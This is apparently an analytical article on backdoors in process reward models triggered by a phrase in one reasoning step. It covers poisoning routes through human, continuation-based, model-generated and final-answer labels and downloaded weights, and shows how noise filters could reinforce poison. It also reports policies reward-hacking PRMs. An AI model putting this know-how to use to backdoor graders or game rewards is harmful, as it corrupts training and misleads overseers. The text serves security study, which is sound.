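# Backdoors in process reward models triggered by a phrase in one reasoning step

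## What a process reward model is and what a trigger in one step would do

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a written solution. Most PRMs score solutions to mathematics or programming problems, which a language model works through line by line before it states an answer. Developers use the step scores as a reward when training the language model, or to help choose among several solutions it has written. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. If the trigger of a backdoored PRM is a phrase inside one reasoning step, the PRM gives that step a high score whether or not the step is sound.

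An outcome reward model is a simpler alternative to a PRM. It gives one score to the whole solution, usually for its final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument for scoring each step instead, which is that a single score for a long chain of reasoning is a sparse signal and can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A PRM addresses these problems, but it is also a learned model, so anyone who can influence its training data or weights can influence what it rewards.

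### How a PRM scores a step

Consider a short problem. A coat costs $80. A shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. How much change does a customer get from $100? A language model answers in five steps:

1. The discount is 25% of 80, which is 20.
2. The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60.
3. The tax is 10% of 80, which is 8.
4. The total is 60 + 8 = 68.
5. The change is 100 − 68 = 32.

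Step 3 is wrong. The tax applies to 60, so it is 6, and the correct change is 34. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct but relies on the wrong figure from step 3. Suppose a PRM gives the five steps scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. These illustrative scores are the running example from here on.

To produce them, the PRM needs to know where one step ends and the next begins. The boundary is often a double line break or a special marker, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and the PRM makes its prediction only at that point. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a marker after every step, take the model's internal state at the marker, and pass it through a small network that converts it into a probability. If x is the problem and s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps, the score of step t is

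rₜ = PRM(x, s₁, …, sₜ), a number between 0 and 1.

The PRM therefore scores step 3 of the coat problem after reading the problem and steps 1 to 3, and it scores step 5 after reading everything. Later text doesn't affect earlier scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an exception called BiPRM, which adds a second pass from right to left so that later steps help to assess earlier ones.

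The same score can mean different things in different PRMs. Some PRMs estimate whether the step is correct, so a score of 0.3 for step 3 means a 30% probability that the step is correct. Others estimate the chance that the solution, continued from this step, will reach the right answer. In that case, 0.3 means that about three continuations in ten would still arrive at 34, perhaps because the model writing them notices the mistake about the tax. *Math-Shepherd*, an influential 2023 method, bases its training labels on the chance of reaching the right answer. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, a model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction that reach the reference answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) objects that correctness is intrinsic to a step, whereas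 the success rate also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model is more likely than a weak one to reach the right answer after a bad step.

The running example fits the first reading better, because step 4 does not fix the tax error and so should not raise the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.7. Even under the first reading, it is debatable what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. Gadetsky and colleagues avoid this problem by training only on the position of the first wrong step.

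Both kinds of PRM are in use. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested two open families, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the probability of success, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which locates the first error. The difference affects how one should combine step scores into a score for the whole solution, and probably also how a trigger would work. In a PRM that forecasts success, a planted phrase would raise the forecast for the entire solution, and the error could plausibly persist into later steps. In a PRM that judges correctness, the backdoor has to affect only the score of the step that contains the phrase.

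PRMs also differ in what they produce. A discriminative PRM outputs only a number. A generative PRM writes a critique before giving its verdict, and its score is often the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no". *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) prints a model's critique of a four-step solution about a block with one corner cube cut out. The critique recomputes the surface area of the original block, goes back and forth on whether the cut changes it, concludes that three new faces replace the three lost ones, and marks each step as correct. The paper compares this model, trained on 1,000 such critiques covering about 8,000 step labels, with a discriminative PRM trained on 712,000 step labels.

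A human reviewer can inspect a critique, but the critique may not have been checked directly during training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PRM that writes out its thoughts, labels every step, and predicts whether the whole solution is right. Only the prediction about the whole solution earns a reward in training, so the step labels, which users later rely on, receive no direct supervision.

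### Training reward and guide to search

The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many solutions, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that received higher rewards. An outcome reward is given only at the end of a solution, while a PRM gives a reward after every step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the training objective as the expected sum of those step rewards. According to *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), most methods that use a PRM in reinforcement learning treat its scores as rewards and maximise their total, although the scores are often heavily biased.

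The other use leaves the policy unchanged and applies more computation to each problem. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N complete solutions and the PRM picks one. In beam search, the PRM scores partial solutions at each step, and the policy continues only the best. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses targeted revision, in which the policy keeps the steps before the lowest-scoring one and rewrites everything from that step on. This works as intended on the coat problem, where step 3 scores lowest, so the policy keeps steps 1 and 2 and tries the tax again.

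PRMs are the minority choice in reinforcement learning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, state that most work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still rewards only the final answer. That approach underlies many current reasoning models. It replaces the reward model with a checking function, such as a comparison with a known answer or a unit test, as a later chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, and PRMs as open to bias and to reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

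PRMs are used in training when checks on the final result give too little feedback to learn from. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data analysis model trained with process rewards reached 78.73% accuracy on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, outperforming the same training with outcome rewards alone. Sparse feedback is also a problem in industry. *Forge* (2026) describes the system that the Chinese company MiniMax used to train its M2.5 model. Its agents work in contexts of up to 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a single result may depend on thousands of actions. MiniMax used a composite reward, part of which monitors quality along the way. That part could come from rules instead of a learned PRM, so *Forge* is better evidence that step-level feedback is used at industrial scale than that PRMs are.

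Search and selection are the more established uses of PRMs. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) treats verifiers, including PRMs, as central to getting better answers from extra computing, and cites work in which their advantage over methods without a verifier grows with the computing budget. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues still listed verification, search and self-correction alongside reinforcement learning as tasks in which PRMs have become important. All of this evidence concerns research papers and one company's training system, so it doesn't show what share of deployed models use PRMs.

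### Backdoored graders and backdoored reasoners

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison training data. The attacker inserts the trigger into some examples and gives them the label the trigger is meant to produce. The poison rate is the share of examples the attacker has altered or supplied. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs and does what the attacker intends when the trigger is present. A trigger can be a fixed word or sentence, or something less conspicuous, such as a style or a grammatical construction.

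Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstrations of backdoors in graders in *BadJudge*. They fine-tuned a language model to rate answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned part of its training data. Putting a one-word trigger in 1% of the data tripled the attacker's score. When the attacker fully controlled the poisoned examples, a model that deserved 1.5 out of 5 received 4.9. Judges of this type learn from data that pair written feedback with a score, so including a critique does not by itself prevent a backdoor.

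The work needed to poison a dataset depends on its size as well as the poison rate. In Khalifa and colleagues' comparison, a rate of one per cent would mean poisoning 7,120 of the 712,000 labels behind the discriminative PRM, but only ten of their 1,000 critiques.

Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves normally on clean inputs. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes this pattern in a reward model that compares two answers. The model ranks clean pairs correctly but ranks the worse answer higher when that answer contains the trigger. One of the triggers in those experiments was a fixed sentence, which is close in form to a phrase in a reasoning step.

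All of these are backdoored graders, as is the PRM considered here. A separate, larger literature covers backdoored reasoners, where the model that solves the problem goes wrong. The nearest case is *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), whose trigger also appears inside the reasoning steps. *DarkMind* hides instructions in the template of a customised chatbot. When the model's own reasoning contains, say, a plus sign, the hidden rule swaps it for a minus sign, and the error carries through the remaining steps to a wrong answer. The user's question contains nothing unusual. On OpenAI's o1, the attack succeeded more than 93.8% of the time in several kinds of reasoning task.

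The trigger in *DarkMind* changes the solution, whereas the trigger in a backdoored PRM changes only the score given to a solution the policy has already written. Checking answers on a test set will expose a backdoored reasoner if the test set activates the trigger. Checking the policy's answers can expose a backdoored PRM only after its scores have affected which solutions are kept or what the policy learns.

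### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most direct aim is to make the reward model rate wrong solutions highly. If the model is used to train a policy, this would teach the policy to prioritize using the phrase over reasoning soundly. A search that uses the model to choose among solutions would rank a faulty solution, or a program with a security hole, first.

A commercial attacker may care more about outranking competitors than about causing errors. In *BadJudge*, the attacker wants the judge to prefer the attacker's own model. Tong and colleagues also examine the reverse attack, in which the trigger earns the lowest score and the attacker gets a rival's model to write it. The rival might, for instance, build on weights the attacker has published. A PRM that ranks solutions from several suppliers' models would be open to both attacks.

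An attacker could also sabotage the PRM by choosing a phrase that ordinary solutions often contain. Good and bad solutions would then both rank highly, and the PRM's scores would no longer separate them. This attack is the easiest to notice because the PRM would also do badly on standard tests.

In the judge experiments, the attacker controlled the model that wrote the trigger. Tong and colleagues trained that model on data in which every example carried the trigger, and confirmed by hand that the model always wrote it. A developer who trains with a PRM normally uses a policy the attacker has never touched, so the phrase appears only as often as that policy happens to write it. This frequency is the policy's emission rate, and if none of the policy's solutions activate the backdoor, it does no harm.

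### The running example with a trigger

Now suppose step 3 of the coat problem contains the trigger, an unremarkable phrase such as "as one readily checks". The step still gives the tax incorrectly as 8, but the PRM scores it at 0.99 instead of 0.3.

Steps 4 and 5 do not contain the phrase, but the PRM's input still includes step 3 when it scores them, so the phrase may raise their scores to 0.99 too. Carry-over is this rise in later steps' scores caused by a trigger in an earlier step. Steps 1 and 2 keep their scores with or without carry-over, because the PRM scores them before it reaches the phrase.

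| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Trigger in step 3, no carry-over | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Trigger in step 3, with carry-over | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Carry-over does not always help the attacker. The revision procedure of Deng and colleagues rewrites a solution from its lowest-scoring step. With the trigger but no carry-over, the lowest score is 0.6 at step 5, so the policy keeps steps 1 to 4, including the wrong tax, and rewrites only the last line. With carry-over, the lowest score is 0.8 at step 2, so the policy rewrites from there and discards the bad step along with its trigger.

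Whether a poisoned PRM would show carry-over is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who searched for token strings that would raise unpoisoned PRMs' scores for flawed solutions. For the Qwen model, they placed the string between the problem and the solution because text after the first wrong step could not affect the result. A 100-token string lowered the average score from 0.658 to 0.437, the opposite of what they were searching for. Earlier text can evidently change the scores of what follows, but this result does not show a lasting increase.

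### The evidence available

No known published experiment has planted a trigger for a single reasoning step in a PRM and then followed it through reinforcement learning or search. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) discusses backdoors in process reward models, but it uses the term from causal statistics and involves no attacker. In that field, a backdoor path runs through a hidden common cause. In this paper, the common causes are features such as style or step length, which affect both how a solution reads and how annotators score it.

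Judgements about step-level triggers therefore have to rely on three kinds of indirect evidence. The first is experiments with backdoored judges and reward models, such as *BadJudge*. These show that a grader can learn a trigger from a small share of poisoned data, but the graders score complete answers rather than individual steps. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) also trains a policy against a poisoned reward model, whose preferences reverse when a secret word is present. However, that word comes at the end of the user's prompt, so the attacker does not have to wait for the policy to write it.

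Policies can also learn to exploit PRMs that nobody has poisoned. Tiwari and colleagues trained policies on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of answers were correct, and the team attributes 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise found that a PRM trained on correct labels was prone to rapid reward hacking. Training can therefore find and amplify features that a PRM overrates, but it has not been shown to find a particular phrase that an attacker chose in advance. A phrase that the policy seldom writes may be harder to find than a general style.

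The remaining kind is calculation. The published rules for combining scores, crediting steps and selecting solutions determine what a trigger would do next, given step scores like those in the table. The arithmetic is exact, but the 0.99 is an assumption.

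## Finding where poisoned labels or weights could enter

A PRM could learn to score a flawed step at 0.99 from poisoned training labels, or a developer could download weights that already contain the backdoor. Poisoning the labels requires the phrase to appear in flawed steps and those steps to have positive labels. In most PRM projects, the text and the labels come from different people or programs, so the chances of success depend on which of these sources the attacker controls.

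Step labels come from four main sources, and some PRMs combine two of them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, for example, lists one of the strongest open models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, as trained on both automatic estimates and a stronger model's labels. The table also includes downloaded weights as a fifth entry point.

| Entry point | Who could influence it | Does the attacker need a false label? | Routine check most likely to notice |
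|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Annotators, their employer, anyone who can edit the data file | Yes | A second annotator on the same solutions |
| Labels computed from continuations | Whoever supplies the solutions, the answer key or the model that continues them | Not always | A rerun with an unrelated model; a comparison with the original answer key |
| Labels from a stronger model | Whoever supplies that model or the solutions it reads | Yes, but the model can produce it unaided | Relabelling of a sample by an unrelated model |
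| Labels copied from the final answer | Whoever supplies the solutions or the answer key | No | None, if the answer key is correct |
| Downloaded weights | The publisher, or anyone who can replace the file | The user never sees the labels | A checksum, but only for a replaced file |

### Human labels

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a public dataset from OpenAI. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how people marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. An attacker could poison such labels by taking a job as an annotator, breaking into an annotator's account or altering a copy of the public file.

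Annotators control the labels but not the text. Every solution in PRM800K came from one model, so a dishonest annotator could only have mislabelled phrases that this model already wrote. A short calculation shows how much this limits the attack. A PRM usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a step with label y (1 for good, 0 for bad) and score r is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

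If a PRM cannot distinguish between the steps in a group, such as flawed steps that contain the phrase, it gives them all the same score. Its average loss is lowest when that score equals the share of those steps labelled good. If one dishonest annotator labels 5% of these steps and marks them all as good, while everyone else marks them as bad, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.05. A score of 0.99 would require 99 poisoned steps for every honestly labelled one.

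The attacker needs a phrase that rarely occurs in honestly labelled flawed steps. This usually means adding text as well as labels, which someone who edits the file can do but an annotator cannot.

Lightman and colleagues' method of choosing solutions to label may give some further protection. They retrained their PRM several times during data collection and sent annotators the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest. If early poisoning had trained the PRM to overrate a phrase, wrong solutions containing that phrase would have been more likely to reach honest annotators, who would have marked them down. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could only work for phrases that the solution-writing model uses.

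The answer key provides another check. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain at least one mistake, so a program can flag any such solution whose steps are all labeled positive. The program cannot check whether the annotator marked the right step. In the coat problem, it would accept a negative label on step 4 instead of step 3. A second annotator would probably notice that error.

### Labels computed from continuations

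Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and removed duplicates. Another model, the completer, then wrote eight continuations from each step. A step was labelled good if at least one of its eight continuations reached the right answer, and the PRM learned from this label rather than from the fraction that succeeded. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

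Even without an attacker, this rule labels many flawed steps as good. If three in ten continuations reach the right answer despite the tax error in step 3, the chance that at least one of eight will is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for writing software tests, uses a stricter rule for some steps, including the first, and requires at least half of the continuations to succeed. With eight continuations, that threshold would lower the chance of labeling step 3 as good from 94% to 19%.

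An attacker may therefore not need to falsify anything. Anyone who contributes solutions to the dataset could put the phrase in flawed steps from which the completer tends to recover, and the labelling program would mark those steps as good. Rerunning the program would confirm the labels. A human reviewer would see that the steps are wrong, but would also find many similar labelling errors with innocent causes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared labels of this kind with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of only 61% to 67%, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. Reviewers in the software-testing project found fewer errors, correcting 46 of the 450 labels they checked by hand, or about 10%. However, the tasks differ, and seeing the existing labels may have made those reviewers more inclined to accept them.

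An attacker could also tamper with the answer key or the completer. A false reference answer would make wrong solutions look good, but it would affect every solution to that problem, with or without the phrase, so it is a poor way to plant a trigger. Comparing the key with the original benchmark would also reveal the change. Tampering with the completer could be more selective, because its behaviour could depend on the phrase. Rerunning the labelling with an unrelated completer would then produce different labels, although the developer would have to separate these differences from ordinary disagreement between models.

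### Labels from a stronger model

Developers can also use a stronger language model to label each step. If that model has a backdoor, it will label steps containing the phrase as good, and the new PRM will learn from false labels that no person wrote or edited. In their smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label the training data for small ones. Nobody attacked that setup, but a backdoor in the large PRM could have passed directly to the small ones through those labels. The labelling model also processes the text of the solutions, so an attacker who supplies solutions could include text designed to change its labels.

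Human audits of these labels can be very small. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a system that answers questions by searching documents, using labels from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The team checked 50 solutions by hand and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's step labels. If 1% of the solutions were poisoned, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. A sample with one poisoned solution would show a single disagreement beyond the existing 16%.

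A second audit, which used a frontier model as the checker, measured agreement by type of step. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds anything useful, and notes that reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit. But for a PRM that scores mostly reasoning, a trigger phrase would sit in these steps.

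### Labels copied from the final answer

The method that takes the least work is to give every step the label of the final answer, as *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. In the coat problem, all five steps would get 0, including the correct steps 1 and 2. If a solution contains a mistake that is later corrected and the final answer is right, every step would get 1, including the mistake. To cope with these labeling errors, the PRM can assign part of its probability to a third category, called the buffer, when its prediction of right or wrong is uncertain.

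*FreePRM*, which uses crude labels based on final answers, scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a PRM must find the first wrong step of a solution or recognise that there is none. A PRM trained on the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Developers therefore have a good reason to use final-answer labels. However, an attacker can poison the training data without any false labels by supplying solutions that contain the trigger phrase and reach the right answer, and the labels will all match the answer key.

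*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attack that exploits the same gap in a model that writes solutions. The attack poisons the reasoning in the training examples but leaves their final answers correct, and it splits the false reasoning across several examples so that no single one contains all of it. The paper found such attacks hard to carry out, partly because the model becomes more capable when it reasons. That obstacle may matter less for a PRM, which only has to give a high score.

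It is unclear whether an attacker can plant a strong trigger using only correctly labeled examples. If the rest of the text already explains why an example deserves a good label, the grader can predict the label without learning the phrase. Tong and colleagues tested this by adding triggers only to training examples that already had the top score. The average score of the attacker's model rose from 1.31 to 2.33 out of 5 when the trigger was a rare word, but fell slightly when it was a writing style or a sentence structure.

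The weak result for judges is not a strong reason to dismiss this route. ProAttack, a method described in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, achieved success rates near 100% against text classifiers on several benchmarks without changing a label or inserting unusual words. A PRM that makes a yes-or-no decision about each step resembles those classifiers more than it resembles a judge with a five-point scale. Final-answer labels also supply flawed text with a good label, which the judge experiment lacked.

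### Downloaded weights

Many teams download a PRM from one of several open families instead of training their own. A malicious publisher controls the text, the labels and the poison rate, and the user has no training data to inspect. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but it can't show whether the publisher put a backdoor in it. A backdoor in a base model could also conceivably survive the model's conversion into a PRM. Sun and colleagues, for instance, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

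Tong and colleagues count poisoned weights as the strongest form of access, but they regard most real cases as extreme scenarios, such as internal sabotage or hacking. This seems to understate the risk for PRMs, because people routinely download weights from public repositories.

The usual acceptance test is a benchmark score, which is too imprecise to reveal a small loss of quality. Sun and colleagues report a ProcessBench score of 31.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2, an open PRM, while *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports 46.6 for the same model. When two evaluations of one model can differ by 15 points, nobody will notice a backdoor that lowers the score by a point or two.

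### Why noise filters may miss poison

Several methods try to remove errors from automatic labels, but they mostly assume that the errors are random. If a third of the labels on flawed steps are wrong at random, the score that best fits the labels rises to about a third, whatever phrases the steps contain. But if flawed steps with a trigger phrase are consistently labeled positive, the best-fitting score for them is 1, and the PRM can learn this as easily as any genuine pattern.

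The second stage of the method in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* shows how a filter could fail. An initial PRM trains on all the data, then scores every training step. If the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the PRM trains again. The method assumes that a large gap is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction.

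Suppose the initial PRM has already learned the trigger, and the training data contain step 3 of the coat problem with the phrase and a poisoned label of 1. The PRM scores the step at 0.99, so the gap is 0.01 and the procedure keeps the poisoned label. If another solution has the phrase in a flawed step correctly labeled 0, the PRM scores that step at 0.99 too. The gap is then 0.99, so the procedure replaces the correct label with 0.99, and the next round of training strengthens the backdoor.

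If the initial PRM has barely learned the trigger, the same filter could weaken the backdoor instead of reinforcing it. The PRM might score the poisoned step at 0.2, and the filter would then replace the false label with that score, removing most of the poison. This follows from the published rule, but no one has tested it on poisoned data.

The buffer in *FreePRM* may have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues prove that the buffer reduces a label's influence on the PRM by at least the square of the buffer probability. This protects the PRM from labels it is unsure about. If a phrase reliably predicts the label, the PRM has little uncertainty, so both the buffer probability and the protection would probably be close to zero.

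Filters that use something other than the PRM's own scores should do better. The first stage of the noise-aware method uses a language model to read the continuations that reached the right answer. If a continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled, it no longer counts in that step's favour. This would remove some of the flawed steps that get good labels without any label tampering. In the most favourable comparison, it raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 71%, so about three in ten labels still differed from the human ones.

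Another approach is to require two sources to agree. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes two published PRMs that write critiques. Their developers trained them on a large model's critiques, keeping only those that agreed with human labels or continuation estimates. False labels from a dishonest annotator or a backdoored labelling model would then have to get past an independent source.

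### Experiments on poisoned graders

Since no poisoning experiment on a PRM is known as of December 2026, the nearest evidence comes from models that grade whole responses.

*BadJudge* has the most useful design for judging exposure because it varies what the attacker controls. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for a judge based on Mistral-7B. They then gave the judge a model's answers to 80 prompts, with the trigger in every answer. The table shows how often the judge awarded the top score before and after poisoning.

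| What the attacker chooses | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Text and labels | 0% → 25% | 13.8% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
| Text, labels and which examples to poison | 0% → 93.8% | 5% → 62.5% | 5% → 87.5% |

In the second row, the attacker poisoned examples at random, including some that already had the top score. In the third, they poisoned only examples that had deserved a lower score, so only the trigger could explain the new label. For the rare word, this change raised the result from 25% to 93.8%. The earlier calculation would not have predicted the increase, because the rare word always appeared with the top label in both cases, making 5 out of 5 the best score for any response containing it. A grader could learn such a consistent link between trigger and label, but the experiment shows that the grader may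 not learn it fully.

Other runs poisoned less of the data. When an attacker with full control poisoned 1% of it, the judge rated the attacker's model first 76.4% of the time according to the paper's introduction, while the results section gives the share of top scores as 81.2%. A dishonest annotator who can't choose which examples to poison should expect a much lower rate.

Backdoors damaged normal performance in some graders more than in others. A small safety filter kept its accuracy on clean inputs at 92.7%, while the rate at which it passed unsafe prompts containing the trigger rose from 45% to 83%. But a judge that compared two answers dropped from 78.75% to 53.8% clean accuracy under full control, which any standard test would reveal.

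*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* places a trigger in one of two competing answers and poisons 1% of the data. It tests the attack on four datasets and two reward models, one based on LLaMA-7B and the other on the much smaller GPT-2. The trigger was either the word "GOOD!" or the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" On average, the attack succeeded in 86% of cases with the word and 88% to 90% with the sentence. The LLaMA model's accuracy on clean data stayed within a percentage point of its original 75.3%. The attack success rates somewhat overstate the effect of the poison, because a model with 75.3% accuracy already prefers the worse answer in about a quarter of pairs.

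The paper argues that such attacks are probably not feasible in practice because most institutions select and guard their data carefully. That argument is weaker for PRMs built from public material. For example, Sun and colleagues trained on problems and solutions from the public *Math-Shepherd* dataset.

A poisoned reward model does not always produce a poisoned policy. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* tests both the reward model and the policy, using about 42,500 pairs of responses in which an annotator had chosen the less harmful one. The attack added a secret word to the end of some prompts and reversed the annotator's choice. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on clean prompts did not fall, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The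 backdoor appeared in the trained policy only when the poison rate reached about 5%.

The two rates in this tenfold gap produced different degrees of success. At 0.5%, accuracy was 42.5%, which is close to chance, so the secret word mostly stopped the reward model from telling harmful responses from harmless ones. At 5%, accuracy was 28.2%, so the model preferred the harmful response in more than seven pairs out of ten. The policy may have needed that stronger signal.

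The experiment reused the same prompts in both stages, so the higher poison rate also put the secret word in more of the reinforcement learning prompts. A poison rate of 3% was enough with a second round of training, or when the poison was confined to a single harmful topic.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they wrote such responses less consistently for new prompts.

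### From whole responses to single steps

Some of this evidence should carry over to PRMs because the graders in these experiments are, like PRMs, fine-tuned language models. The judge in *BadJudge* and one of the PRMs in *Math-Shepherd* both come from the Mistral family. An ordinary-sounding phrase would also be a plausible trigger. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted natural trigger phrases in language models with success rates above 90% from 200 poisoned examples, and standard clean-up methods often left the rate above 60%.

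The position of the trigger is a larger difference. Rando and Tramèr put it at the end of the prompt, and *BadJudge* put it at the start of the response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a more recent test of backdoored reward models, also puts it in the prompt, which the two competing responses share. None of these experiments placed a phrase in the middle of a long solution and checked whether the grader overrated only that part.

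Poison rates from experiments on judges and ordinary reward models do not translate directly to PRMs. Those models learn one label or preference per example, while PRM800K has nearly 11 labels per solution. An attacker who poisoned one step in each of 1% of its solutions would create 750 false labels, or about 0.09% of the total. That is a smaller share than any of the experiments tested, but more examples than the 212 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. It is not known whether the share or the number of poisoned labels matters more for a PRM.

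A PRM may also have stronger evidence against the score the trigger is meant to produce. The judge in *BadJudge* gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini on only 42.5% of clean answers, so its scoring was loose even without a trigger. A reasoning step can contain an error that can be checked, such as taking 10% of 80 instead of 60. A PRM that reliably spots such errors might be harder to override, though many open PRMs are far from reliable.

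The source of the labels could determine whether a trigger's effect carries over to later steps. If labels are copied from the final answer, every step after the phrase in a right-answer solution has a positive label, so the PRM could learn that the phrase makes everything after it good. If labels are computed from continuations, the last step of a wrong solution gets 0 because its answer is already fixed. Poisoned solutions with wrong answers would then teach the PRM that the phrase's effect wears off before the end. In human-labelled data, carry-over would depend on how the attacker labelled the later steps.

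## Working out what one inflated step does to the score of a whole solution

Suppose the poisoning has worked and a PRM gives 0.99 to any step that contains the phrase. To rank finished solutions, a developer still needs a formula that combines each solution's step scores into one score. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, treats that formula as a component separate from the PRM, because two formulas can pick different solutions from the same step scores. Zheng compared two formulas on 500 competition mathematics problems, with 32 candidate solutions per problem and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. The formulas picked different solutions for 216 problems but found a right answer almost equally often, on 372 and 369 problems. A developer may therefore learn little from an accuracy test about which formula to use, even though the choice affects how much a trigger can raise a solution's score.

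### Four ways to combine step scores

For a solution with k steps scored r₁ to rₖ, the common rules are:

- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores.
- Mean: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k.
- Product: r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.
- Last step: rₖ alone.

The product and the minimum suit PRMs that estimate whether each step is correct. If errors in different steps were independent, the product would be the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum rates a solution by its weakest step alone. Lightman and colleagues tried both on the PRM they trained with human labels, and got the right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The product puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage, because each extra step multiplies the score by a number below 1.

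Using the last step's score as the score of the whole solution suits PRMs that forecast success, because the last forecast already takes in the whole solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen PRM paper, points out that such forecasts depend on one another, so multiplying them makes little sense. In its tests, the last step beat the other two rules for PRMs trained on labels from continuations, but did worse than both for PRMs trained on labels from people or a stronger model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar split. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last step best for a forecasting PRM, and notes that this amounts to using the PRM as an outcome reward model.

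In practice, the choice of how to combine step scores is less consistent. *Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum, although its labels come from continuations. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, and the minimum for three others that output real-valued scores. Gadetsky and colleagues chose the last step's score after it beat the product by a point on average with one small policy and tied with it on a larger one.

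The mean step score is the default in *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), whose PRM scores reasoning about images, and in *TrajSelector* (2025), which uses a small scoring model to pick among long solutions. Its weakness is that flawed solutions still earn credit for their sound steps. When *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked language models by their average step score, the lowest-ranked model therefore kept about 77% of the top model's score. On a stricter measure that penalises the first error, the gap between top and bottom was about 52%.

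### The coat problem under each rule

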